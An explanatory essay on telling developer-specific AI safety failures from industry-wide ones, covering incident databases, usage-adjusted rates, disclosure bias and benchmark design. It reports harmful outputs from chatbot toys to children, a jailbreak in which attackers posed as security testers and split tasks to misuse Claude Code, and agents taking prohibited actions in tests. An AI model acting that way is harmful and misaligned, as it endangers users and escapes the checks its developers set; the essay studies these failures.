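# Whether safety failures cluster in particular AI developers, and how to tell company practices from industry-wide risks

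## What the claim says and what would make it true

A few companies train the large AI models behind today's chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. These systems sometimes do harm, such as when a chatbot gives a teenager advice on self-harm or a software agent breaks into a computer it had no permission to enter. People who report such events often add that the company involved is more careless than its competitors. This claim is hard to check because a company can have a long list of reported failures because it is careless, because its products are popular, or because it gets more press coverage than competitors with the same fault.

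### Developers, deployers, models and products

A model is the trained system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A product is what people use, and it combines the model with instructions, filters, memory, age checks and an interface. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides how to release it, and the deployer is the company that puts the model into a product. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. Here, a safety failure is an output or action that causes serious harm or breaks a safety rule set by the developer or specified in a test. A failure counts as an incident if it happens outside a planned test and someone reports it.

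*Article 3*, the European Commission's page of definitions for the European Union's AI Act, divides the roles differently. A "provider" puts a model or system on the market under its own name, while a "deployer" is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses a system under its authority. A toymaker that builds a chatbot into a toy is closer to the Act's "downstream provider".

One such toy shows why the roles need separating. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund bought four toys with chatbots inside. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, which ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma said where to find knives, pills and matches in a house. In conversations of up to an hour, it explained sex positions and brought up role-play between teachers and students without a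 cue from the tester. Much of this would be unremarkable in a chatbot for adults but is a failure in a teddy bear, even though the model and the words may be exactly the same.

Product design also affects how a model's weaknesses appear in use. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. Miko 3, a small robot in the same test, mostly did not remember earlier prompts, so the testers could not lead it step by step towards a forbidden topic. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name, kept to its limits even in long conversations. At least three of the four toys seemed to rely in part on some version of ChatGPT, but the makers of Miko 3 and the rocket do not state exactly which model they use. The test is therefore suggestive, but it was not a controlled experiment with one model in three toys.

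The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that a model nobody can misuse is about as realistic as a computer nobody can use for bad ends. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts part of this but rejects it as a general rule, because some safeguards work best in the model, others work best in the surrounding system, and it takes skill to tell which. Kumma fits the reply better than the original essay, since safeguards that weaken over a long conversation are a fault in the model, while the deployer chose to sell hour-long conversations to children.

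*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety work, which is done on the model apart from any particular use, from "downstream" safety, which concerns the context of use. A claim about a developer is mostly about its upstream choices, but also about its choice of customers. A failure in a customer's product counts against the developer only to the extent that it would recur in other products built on the same model, or that the developer should have denied the customer access to the model.

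### Four patterns that produce a list of failures

If a company's name appears repeatedly in reports of failures, there are several possible explanations, and each leads to different expectations. All developers may fail at about the same rate, and this company's products may be more widely used. There may be a developer effect, meaning a difference between developers that remains after an analyst has allowed for other stated differences. Some types of product may fail more often regardless of who makes them, such as companion chatbots, image tools or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Or several developers may fail together from a shared cause, such as a common training method, a common supplier or the same commercial pressure.

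| Pattern | Peers | Successive models from one developer | After one company changes its practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | Fail about as often for the same amount of use | Improve or worsen in step with the industry | Its rate hardly moves, because the limit lies in the technology |
| Developer effect | Fail less under the same conditions | Keep the gap from one generation to the next, unless practice changes | Its own rate moves and its peers' rates do not |
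| Product class | Fail as often if they sell the same kind of product | Get worse when the developer enters the class, better when it leaves | Its product may improve, while rival products of that kind go on failing |
| Shared cause | Fail in the same way, often around the same time | Fail for as long as the cause lasts | Little changes unless the company removes the cause; a repair at the source helps everyone |

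Two models can fail equally often without sharing a cause. If each fails on 10 of 100 test prompts and the failures are unrelated, both should fail on about one of the same prompts (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). If they both fail on the same eight or nine, something probably connects the failures. Some overlap is normal, though, because some prompts are hard for every model, so an analyst has to compare the overlap with that of other pairs of models before suspecting a common supplier or method.

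Showing that a safety failure is specific to a class of products requires a comparison with products outside that class. In April 2025 the watchdog Common Sense Media tested three companion apps, Nomi, Character AI and Replika, and judged them unsafe for minors, according to AFP's *AI companions present risks for young users, US watchdog warns* (2025). The shared verdict could reflect a fault in companion apps or in all chatbots, and only a test of ordinary chatbots with the same questions could show which.

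Real cases tend to have both company-specific and shared causes. After the report on Kumma, FoloToy briefly withdrew all its products, and it later changed the bear following an internal safety audit (The National, 2025). But another company's toy had similar problems, which suggests that the fault was not FoloToy's alone. Futurism's *Toys With Emotions* reported that, in a further round of PIRG tests, a toy rabbit from Alilo defined "kink" when asked and introduced new sexual concepts unprompted. The rabbit purportedly ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

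That points to either the product class or OpenAI's models as a shared cause. When the PIRG testers switched Kumma to a model from another developer, Mistral, the bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, which suggests that OpenAI's models are not to blame for everything. This is weak evidence because it is a single answer on a single topic. The firmer behaviour of Miko 3 and the stuffed rocket suggests that a toymaker can do a good deal about the problem whatever the product class.

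### Making the claim testable

The claim "Company X is less safe" is too vague to test unless it specifies the type of failure, the peers X is compared with, the unit of exposure used to calculate the failure rate, the period covered, and who measures the failures. The toy tests show how much each of these choices can change the answer.

Whether one company looks worse than its peers depends on which failure is measured. Kumma was the only one of the three working toys to fail badly on sexual content in long conversations. But Kumma and Miko 3 both said where to find matches, Miko 3 with the user's age set to five, and all three toys said where to find plastic bags. A comparison based on plastic bags would therefore show no difference between the companies. The fourth toy, Robot MINI, was left out of the comparison because it could not hold an internet connection, which is not evidence that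 it was safe. The choice of peers matters just as much. FoloToy's peers are other toymakers and OpenAI's are other developers, and a result about one group does not carry over to the other.

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, for example the number of users, conversations or agent runs. It turns a count into a rate:

failure rate = failures / exposure

Common Sense Media reported that 27% of the outputs in its tests of AI toys were inappropriate for children. The share of conversations with at least one inappropriate output would be different, and usually higher. If 1% of a toy's answers are bad, and bad answers occur independently, a child who hears 50 answers has about a 40% chance of hearing at least one bad one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If one company publishes a rate per output and another publishes a rate per conversation, the two rates can't be compared.

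A rate can also be calculated for a whole market. For ordinary toys, Murray and colleagues report that Americans buy about 3 billion toys and games a year, and that toy-related deaths and emergency-room injuries among children 14 and under total at least 150,000. That is roughly 5 per 100,000 toys sold. Sales are only a stand-in for exposure, since children also get hurt on toys bought years ago.

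The period a claim covers matters because products can change within weeks. A statement about Kumma that was true in early November 2025 may have been false after FoloToy's audit. Periods also differ in how well people notice and report harm. Emergency-room visits for toy injuries fell in 2020 and 2021, and many observers suspect that families were avoiding hospitals during the pandemic.

Outside testers choose the questions, and they may choose ones that no ordinary user would ask. PIRG's researchers admitted that a child was unlikely to bring up "kink", and they described the answers they printed as a sample because the toys' answers to the same question varied. Companies know far more about their own products' failures but have a reason to keep quiet about them. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, explains in *Notes for the Growing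 AI Safety Ecosystem* that people suing a company may obtain its written record of harms.

Take, then, the vague claim "OpenAI's models aren't safe for children". A testable version (with invented details) might run:

> In November 2025, a laboratory held 500 half-hour conversations with each of five models, using the same toy instructions and the same script. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and those that Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI then offered to toymakers. GPT-4o gave sexually explicit answers in a larger share of conversations than the other models did. None of the five companies paid the laboratory.

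It is clear what evidence would disprove this claim, but the claim is much narrower than the original. Even if true, it would not show how the five compare on self-harm or dangerous objects, or how often a real child, speaking without a script, would hear such an answer.

### How often and how badly

A failure rate counts every failure equally, regardless of severity. Suppose company A's chatbot fails 300 times per million conversations, always by using crude language, while company B's fails 3 times per million, each time by giving practical help for a suicide. A's failure rate is a hundred times higher, but few parents would prefer B's chatbot.

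The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. One way to combine them is to multiply each failure rate by a weight for severity and add up the results. If one of B's failures weighs as much as 1,000 of A's, B scores 3,000 against A's 300 and is the riskier company. If it weighs only as much as 50, B scores 150 and A is riskier. The choice of weight is a moral judgment that can't be settled by testing, so a sound comparison gives a separate rate for each grade of severity and shows any weights used. One possible threshold for the top grade is the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes death, serious harm to a person's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

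If grave failures are rare, they are hard to compare between developers. A tester who finds none in 1,000 independent conversations can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a million similar conversations would still produce about 3,000 failures. A clean result on a small test is therefore weak evidence about the failures people worry about most.

### Why the answer matters, and the order of the checks

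Anyone who mistakes an industry-wide problem for one company's, or the reverse, will correct the wrong party. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), but the suspension dealt with only one deployer. PIRG then tried signing up with five developers as a prospective toymaker, and Futurism's *Model Behavior* reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive vetting questions. The testers built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the five platforms, in under 15 minutes each. Blaming FoloToy alone would still let other toymakers get access the same way.

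Anthropic asked the testers what they meant to build and whether it was for minors, so it would also be a mistake to say only that the industry doesn't vet its customers. Asking takes little effort, and it doesn't by itself show that fewer unsafe toys run on Anthropic's models. But it does show that the other four companies could have asked too, and calling the problem industry-wide would excuse them for not doing so.

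McGregor credits aviation's safety record to a blameless culture, in which people report failures because the system exists to prevent a repeat. Ranking AI companies by reported incidents would penalize those that report most candidly, so an incident count can only be a starting point for further checking.

Once the claim is in its five-part form, the analyst divides the number of reported incidents by usage, because a gap that only reflects a difference in usage needs no further explanation. The analyst then runs the same test on every developer's model. If a gap remains, they allow for the age, size and openness of the models and look for causes that several developers share. These steps should come before tracing a particular failure, such as the sexualised pictures from Grok's image editing, to decisions inside a company.

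## Counting incidents against use

Most published counts of AI incidents by company draw on one source, the AI Incident Database, which McGregor began building in late 2018. Researchers at MIT classify its records in their AI Incident Tracker, and journalists quote the results. To interpret these counts, readers need to know how the two projects define an incident and decide which company it belongs to.

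### How an event becomes a count

Anyone can send the database a news story, court filing or company statement through a web form. The editors treat each document as a report and group reports on the same event under one incident number, so an event counts once however many reports cover it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses data downloaded in March 2025, when the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. Most contributors had sent one report, but a handful, mostly current or former editors, had each sent hundreds. Incident numbers have since passed 1,780.

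*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They normally leave out routine downtime, general criticism of a product and errors that stay inside a test. They don't decide whether an allegation is true.

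This definition includes misuse of tools that worked as intended, such as a scam that uses a cloned voice. These cases are a large part of the record. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* tags 51% of reported incidents as intentionally caused.

Each record in the AI Incident Database has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed party and the system. "Deployer" is broader here than elsewhere because it includes anyone who intentionally used the system, even an attacker. The database's *Chatbot developers* page lists a case in which the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking before his death. That record lists ChatGPT users as both harmed parties and deployers. Another record, about China-linked accounts that reportedly used ChatGPT for covert campaigns, lists OpenAI as a harmed party. An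 analyst who counts every record that names OpenAI would count this one against the company.

Even the records that name a company as developer cover different kinds of problems. One OpenAI record concerns Kenyan workers who reported psychological trauma from labelling graphic text for the company's content filters. One Anthropic record concerns song lyrics that music publishers say the company copied to train Claude; Anthropic denies that this was infringement. Both may be serious, but neither is strong evidence of whether a model behaves safely.

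MIT's tracker adds automatic classification. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends each incident to a Claude model twice. The model first summarizes the incident and classifies it by type of risk and cause, then rates its severity for each of ten kinds of harm. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

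In a later pilot, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated ten incidents. Their severity ratings agreed at only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' final consensus at least that well, but that is a low standard. The severity scores aren't yet reliable enough to show that one company's incidents are more serious than another's, so any such claim has to be based on the cases themselves.

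### What the 14% and 10% measure

The MIT AI Risk Initiative names OpenAI and Meta as the developers with the most reported incidents since 2015, at 14% and 10%. These are shares of the incidents whose developer was among the ten most often reported, not of all incidents. The initiative also lists the developer as unknown for almost half of all reported incidents, and doesn't state whether "unknown" counts as one of the ten.

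The ten probably include "unknown" or some other catch-all label. If all ten were named companies, the eight below Meta would have to share the remaining 76%, an average of 9.5% each. That would put them almost level with Meta, which would be odd in counts of this kind. OpenAI's share of all incidents can be no more than about 7% if the ten are all named companies, but is roughly 9% to 14% if "unknown" is one of them.

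The developer view is also undated. The tracker's current front page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents and doesn't repeat the shares. Anyone who quotes the shares should therefore say that they are undated and that the database keeps growing. Atherton and McGregor also warn that merging two labels for the same company can change its total without any new incident.

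Even if the shares were exact and current, they wouldn't show which companies are safer, most obviously because they don't account for how much each company's products are used. Incidents linked to OpenAI rose steeply in 2023, after the public launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Growth from no users to hundreds of millions would produce that rise even if the failure rate stayed constant. A decline in the product's safety would also produce it, so the count alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

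Another problem with Meta's total is that Meta develops and runs much more than a chatbot. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July includes an internal Meta agent whose advice allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees, a support bot that reportedly let attackers take over Instagram accounts, and an AI-assisted layoff process that allegedly singled out staff on protected leave. Meta also owns Facebook and Instagram, where many scams circulate. Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that Meta "gets implicated" when a scam spreads there, while nobody reports which tool the scammers used to make it.

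Richards and colleagues found that most incidents without a known developer or deployer are deepfakes, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative estimates that systems for generating video, voice or images account for around half of all reported incidents. The unattributed incidents, about half the total, are therefore unlikely to divide among developers in the same proportions as the attributed ones. A chatbot's name usually appears in the conversation that did the harm, but a fake video of a politician may carry no trace of the software used to make it. If 480 of 1,000 incidents were unattributed and one voice-cloning company were behind a tenth of those, 48 of its incidents would be missing from any count by developer.

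### What makes a failure visible

A reported count is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × true failure rate × chance that a failure becomes public

Comparisons between companies usually try to measure the second quantity, but the third may vary just as much from company to company. It depends first on where the output appears. Grok posts many of its answers publicly on X, where strangers can see and count them, while most chatbot conversations stay private until a user, a relative or the company reveals them.

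Press coverage can also skew incident counts. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the database, noted that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging or sensational. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting to be overrepresented in the database. Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents, and that not all of those reach the database.

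The editors' interests also affect which incidents are added. During the Kosovo election campaign, Atherton noticed reports of AI-made videos and searched older local news for more. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, though it is a small country and many of the events were months old. In the same batch, five consecutive records link ChatGPT to violent crimes that took place between February 2025 and April 2026, so someone who saw only the dates of entry might think that ChatGPT had suddenly become dangerous in the spring. Atherton states that such clusters don't measure how often harm involved a particular company.

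Atherton's searches can also correct a geographic bias in the record. In the *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April, he describes searching Balkan news sources and fact-checking services for incidents that the English-language press had missed. But such searches also make it harder to compare two periods, because the editors were looking in different places.

Lawsuits make private conversations public. Besides the case from Lebanon, the *Chatbot developers* page lists suits over a Montreal woman's suicide, a California man's suicide attempt and a Florida pastor's delayed treatment for blood clots in his lungs. All four concern ChatGPT, and all four accounts of what the chatbot did come from the people suing. The suits may reflect a real fault in ChatGPT, but they may also reflect its enormous number of users, or lawyers' preference for a defendant with money and a growing set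 of similar cases. McGregor reports that roughly 2,000 pending suits were awaiting the outcome when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial in March 2026. Suits against a company can accumulate in this way even if its product fails no more often than before.

Finally, a company's incident count depends heavily on what it looks for in its own logs and what it then publishes. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which attackers had used Claude Code, its coding assistant. By Anthropic's account, it noticed the activity in mid-September and traced it to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had posed as security testers and broken the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. They targeted about thirty organisations and breached a few, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign.

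The attack counts as a safety failure because the attackers got past Claude's safeguards and used it against real targets. But the public learned which model they had used because Anthropic was monitoring its customers and chose to publish. A rival that has disclosed no such attack may not have had one, may have missed it, or may have found it and kept quiet. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer would have had no logs to search.

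Suppose, with invented numbers, that spies misuse two companies' models 20 times each. One company catches 15 cases and publishes them all, while the other catches 4 and publishes 1. The more watchful company looks fifteen times worse, because the count rises with vigilance, whatever the company's motive. Disclosure doesn't prove virtue, though. Anthropic sells Claude partly on its reputation for safety, it chose which details to release, and outsiders couldn't check most of them. Anthropic added to its own count again in July 2026, when it disclosed break-ins by its models.

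Monitoring can also create a different kind of incident, in which a company is questioned about how it acted on what it found. After the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said it had earlier flagged and reviewed violent chats by the suspect and banned the account, but had not told the police because it saw no credible and imminent threat. The database lists this under OpenAI with 45 reports. A company that never looked at the chats would not have had to defend a decision about reporting them, even though it would have been no more careful than OpenAI.

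Few companies volunteer an account of what went wrong. Richards and colleagues found formal responses to only 48 of the 962 incidents, even though the database's editors had been asking for them, and many incidents involving large technology companies drew few responses or none. McGregor blames legal liability. He advises companies to let their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the risk of being sued. That might well make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing new.

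### From a count to a rate

An invented example shows how much these adjustments can change a result. In one year, developer A has 60 reported incidents and 1.2 billion weekly users, while developer B has 12 incidents and 60 million weekly users. A has five times as many incidents, but it has only 50 per billion weekly users, compared with 200 for B. The rate ratio, B's rate divided by A's, is 4.

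Both counts are partly luck, so the ratio needs an interval around it. If incidents occur independently, a standard approximation gives the uncertainty of the ratio's logarithm from the two counts alone:

standard error = √(1/60 + 1/12) ≈ 0.32

Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 7.4. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from B having only 12 incidents, so more data on A would hardly narrow the interval. If random variation were the only concern, B would clearly be worse.

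Suppose that a failure at B is three times as likely to become public, perhaps because B's outputs are public or because B publishes the misuse it finds. The ratio then falls to 1.3, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.5, and the evidence no longer shows which developer fails more. That interval is right only if the factor is exactly three. If the factor could be anything from 1.5 to 6, the central estimate alone could be anything from 2.7 down to 0.7. Nobody has measured this factor for real developers, but an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Here, a factor of a little over 2 brings a ratio of 1, meaning equal safety, within the interval, and a factor of 4 lowers the central estimate itself to 1.

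The unit of exposure can matter as much. If B's users hold four times as many conversations a week as A's, the two have the same incident rate per conversation. The number of weekly users also changes during the year. Dividing a year's incidents by December's weekly users makes a fast-growing company look safer than it was, because it had fewer users for most of the year.

The assumption that incidents are independent is also doubtful. One law firm may file several similar suits on the same day, and one faulty update may cause dozens of failures in a week. Twelve incidents with three underlying causes are closer to three pieces of evidence than to twelve, and an interval that accounted for this would be much wider.

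### Picking the worst after the fact

A and B were chosen before anyone saw the counts. Accusations usually start when someone looks at a list of developers, notices the one with the highest total and asks whether that total is too high to be luck. Choosing a developer after seeing the counts makes a false accusation more likely.

Take nine developers that are equally safe and equally used, each expecting four incidents a year. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, a given developer has about a 2.1% chance of reaching nine or more. Tested alone, nine incidents would look like good evidence of a problem. But the chance that at least one of the nine gets there is

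1 − (1 − 0.021)⁹ ≈ 0.18

In about 18% of years, then, at least one ordinary developer has more than twice the expected number of incidents. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the group below 5%, the threshold would have to rise from nine incidents to eleven.

Searching through several kinds of harm makes the problem worse. If the analyst looks separately at five kinds, each with four expected incidents per developer, the chance that some developer reaches nine in at least one of them is about 62%. The best protection is fresh data. An analyst who suspects a developer after this year's count can name it now and wait for next year's, when an ordinary developer has only a 2.1% chance of reaching nine. But this guards only against luck, because if the press has taken a special interest in the company, it will probably still be interested next year.

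### Funnel plots and shrinkage

Statisticians long ago found the same problems in comparisons of hospitals and schools. In *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996), Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued that rankings hide how uncertain each institution's position is, and that differences in the pupils or patients they take in can explain much of an apparent gap. A hospital that accepts the sickest patients may have more deaths even if its surgeons are better. Similarly, a developer whose model powers companion apps for lonely people may have more incidents than one that sells mostly to accountants, even if its safety practices are just as good.

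Spiegelhalter later recommended a chart called a funnel plot for comparing hospitals. Each hospital is a point, with its amount of activity along the bottom and its rate up the side. A horizontal line marks the average rate, and two curves show how far from it a hospital of a given size would usually fall by chance alone. The curves get closer together as size increases, which gives the funnel its shape. A point inside the funnel needs no special explanation, whatever its rank, so closer examination can focus on the points outside it.

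Shrinkage deals with the same problem by changing the estimate. It pulls each institution's rate towards the average, most strongly where there is least data. One simple version adds the same number of imaginary users to every developer's record, along with the incidents they would have at the average rate. The table adds a third invented developer, C, and assumes an industry average of 50 incidents per billion weekly users. The last column adds 5 incidents and 100 million weekly users to each record before calculating the rate.

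| Developer | Incidents | Weekly users | Rate per billion users | Rates that chance would allow (95%) | Rate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1.2 billion | 50 | 38 to 63 | 50 |
| B | 12 | 60 million | 200 | 0 to 117 | 106 |
| C | 1 | 2 million | 500 | 0 to 500 | 59 |

C has by far the worst raw rate, but it had only one incident, which is within the range of chance for so small a company. After shrinkage, C's rate is close to average. B stays outside the funnel, and its rate is still about twice A's after shrinkage. B is therefore the company to investigate, starting with whether its failures are more likely to be noticed. If they are three times as likely to be noticed, its 12 incidents are equivalent to 4, and B moves inside the funnel too.

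The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much developers' true rates differ. Adding 100 million users assumes that they differ moderately, with a typical spread of a little under half the average. Someone who believes that they differ enormously should shrink less, and there are too few large developers to tell from the data who is right. If C really is dangerous, shrinkage will keep its estimate near the average until more people have been harmed. For grave failures, a regulator would therefore do better to examine the single incident than to wait for a rate.

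Crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States are a closer precedent. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. In its first figures, published in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 driver-assistance crashes and Honda for 90. The agency warned against ranking manufacturers on these numbers, which weren't comparable even though reporting was required by law. It didn't know how many miles were driven with each system switched on. Some manufacturers, including Tesla, received crash data automatically from their cars, while others had to wait for a customer to complain, so part of Tesla's higher count came from better detection.

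Waymo publishes the miles its robotaxis have driven without a human at the wheel, so researchers can calculate crashes per million miles and compare that rate with human drivers'. The incidents that Atherton's team added between May and July 2026 include at least six involving Waymo and two involving Zoox, another robotaxi company. Those counts alone would make Waymo look less safe, but mileage figures let researchers check whether it is. No AI developer publishes an equivalent figure for its chatbot, such as monthly conversations by country and age group.

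### What reporting laws would add

A legal duty to report incidents would reduce the role of the press and voluntary disclosure. Three sets of rules impose this duty on developers of the most capable models, and two are already in force.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single event. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would normally fall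 outside it. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised, combined yearly summaries, so they won't show which company had which incident.

The EU's AI Act has a wider definition of a serious incident, which includes a single death. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report: 2 days when a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as to a person's health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents. The separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those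 used in hiring, will start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The only federal measure so far is a bill, H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026. McGregor writes that the bill is meant to define the many competing terms for AI failures and open a path towards federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps.

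These duties would fill part of the gap for the most serious events, though mainly for regulators, because most of the reports are confidential. They would do little for the everyday failures that make up most of the database. None of them requires a developer to report how much people use its model, so the denominator would still be missing. A report under SB 53 must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. The EU's Digital Services Act does require online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months, and OpenAI publishes this figure for ChatGPT's search feature. The figure excludes users outside the EU and counts people instead of conversations, but a regulator could ask every developer for the same number alongside its incident reports.

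## Giving every developer's model the same test

In a planned test, the tester decides how many requests each model receives and can examine every answer, so no failure is hidden in a private conversation. However, the requests may be unlike those of ordinary users. A test can show that one model fails more often than another under stated conditions, but only if those conditions were the same for both.

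### Holding the conditions constant

A model's violation rate is the share of test cases in which it does what it should have refused or avoided. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests to each of two models. Model A complies with 100 and model B with 130, so their violation rates are 10% and 13%. If A and B received different requests, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points, and B's requests may have been harder.

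Using the same requests for both removes that worry and also makes the estimate more precise, because only the requests on which the models differ affect the gap. Say that both fail on 80 requests, A alone fails on 20 and B alone fails on 50. Then

standard error = √(20 + 50 − 30²/1000) / 1000 ≈ 0.0083

and the interval shrinks to between 1.4 and 4.6 points.

The testers also need to record exactly which model they used and when. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as agents, giving each one simulated software tools to carry out tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved unsafely in more than 70% of episodes, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview did much better, so a result recorded only as "Gemini" could refer to either model. Developers also update products without renaming them, so it is best to test every model in the same week.

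Test settings also matter, including how randomly the model chooses words, the maximum length of an answer, and the instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. Jia and colleagues ran every scenario twice, once telling the agent that it was trusted to operate independently within its normal role, and once telling it that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited. The warning lowered the failure rate of most models, so a tester who gave it to only one developer's model would give that developer an unfair advantage.

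Testers also have to choose how to reach the model. A chatbot's app is a complete product, while the company's programming interface gives programmers something closer to the bare model. Testing the app is better for claims about what a teenager will see, and testing the programming interface is better for claims about what a toymaker will build on. Comparing one company's app with another company's bare model mixes up the two kinds of claim. With agents, testers also have to use the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions.

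Because models generate text partly at random, the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. If a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, a single attempt will usually miss it, but five independent attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). Counting any harmful answer in five attempts as a failure therefore produces a much higher violation rate than averaging the five. Either rule is fair if it applies to every model. Testers still need varied requests, because 100 requests sent five times each cover only 100 situations.

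### Scoring refusals

A model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero but is useless. To catch this, testers add harmless requests, including some that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The share the model refuses is its over-refusal rate. It's best to report this alongside the violation rate, because in a combined score, helpful answers can offset harmful ones. For agents, the equivalent check is whether they still finish the task. Jia and colleagues examined safety and task completion together in 2,688 episodes.

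The scoring rule also has to cover answers between a clear refusal and clear compliance. A model may decline to help with arson and then explain why arson is dangerous, or begin to answer a loaded question and run out of space. Reasonable people could score these answers differently, so the testers need to set the rule before they see which company it helps.

### AI judges and AI-written prompts

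Large tests produce more answers than people can read, so testers often have another language model label each answer as safe or unsafe. This judge is usually made by one of the companies being tested. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models tended to rate their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Their experiments were about writing quality, so they don't show how large the effect is when a model judges safety.

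Even a modest bias could create an apparent gap between developers. Suppose two models each give 200 harmful answers to 1,000 requests. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from a rival's model but only 75% of those from its own model family. The measured violation rates would then be 18% and 15%, even though the two models are equally bad. Checking a sample of answers by hand would reveal this, as long as the checkers calculate the judge's error rate separately for each developer.

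Using a model to write the test prompts can also bias the result in either direction. Its prompts may resemble the examples its developer used in safety training, which would help that developer's models. It may refuse to write the worst requests, leaving them out of the test. Or the testers may keep only the prompts that one particular model fails, which makes that model look worse than its rivals.

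Jia and colleagues show how testers can limit these problems. Human experts wrote 112 of the 1,072 scenarios, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote the rest from those examples. GPT-5.4 also played the user who pressed the agent to break a rule, and it was the main judge. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the candidate scenarios for quality, which is a possible source of bias because two other Claude models had the lowest failure rates. Both were under 10%, compared with an average of 47.1% for all twelve models.

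Favouritism by the judge is unlikely to explain Claude's result. Jia and colleagues repeated the judging with models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta, and agreement between pairs of judges was mostly above 0.85 out of 1. None of the four judges came from Anthropic. Meta's Llama 3.3 failed in more than 80% of episodes on the average of all four, even though one of them was a Llama model. The software also recorded every use of a tool that the scenario prohibited, which requires no judge, and these records produced much the same ranking. Claude Opus may still have biased the scenarios towards dangers that Claude models easily recognise. Comparing the rankings on the 112 human-written scenarios and the other 960 would test that.

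### Four sets of benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition collects the scores of eight developers' main models on four groups of benchmarks. The institute's staff retrieved the scores between May 14 and May 31, 2026.

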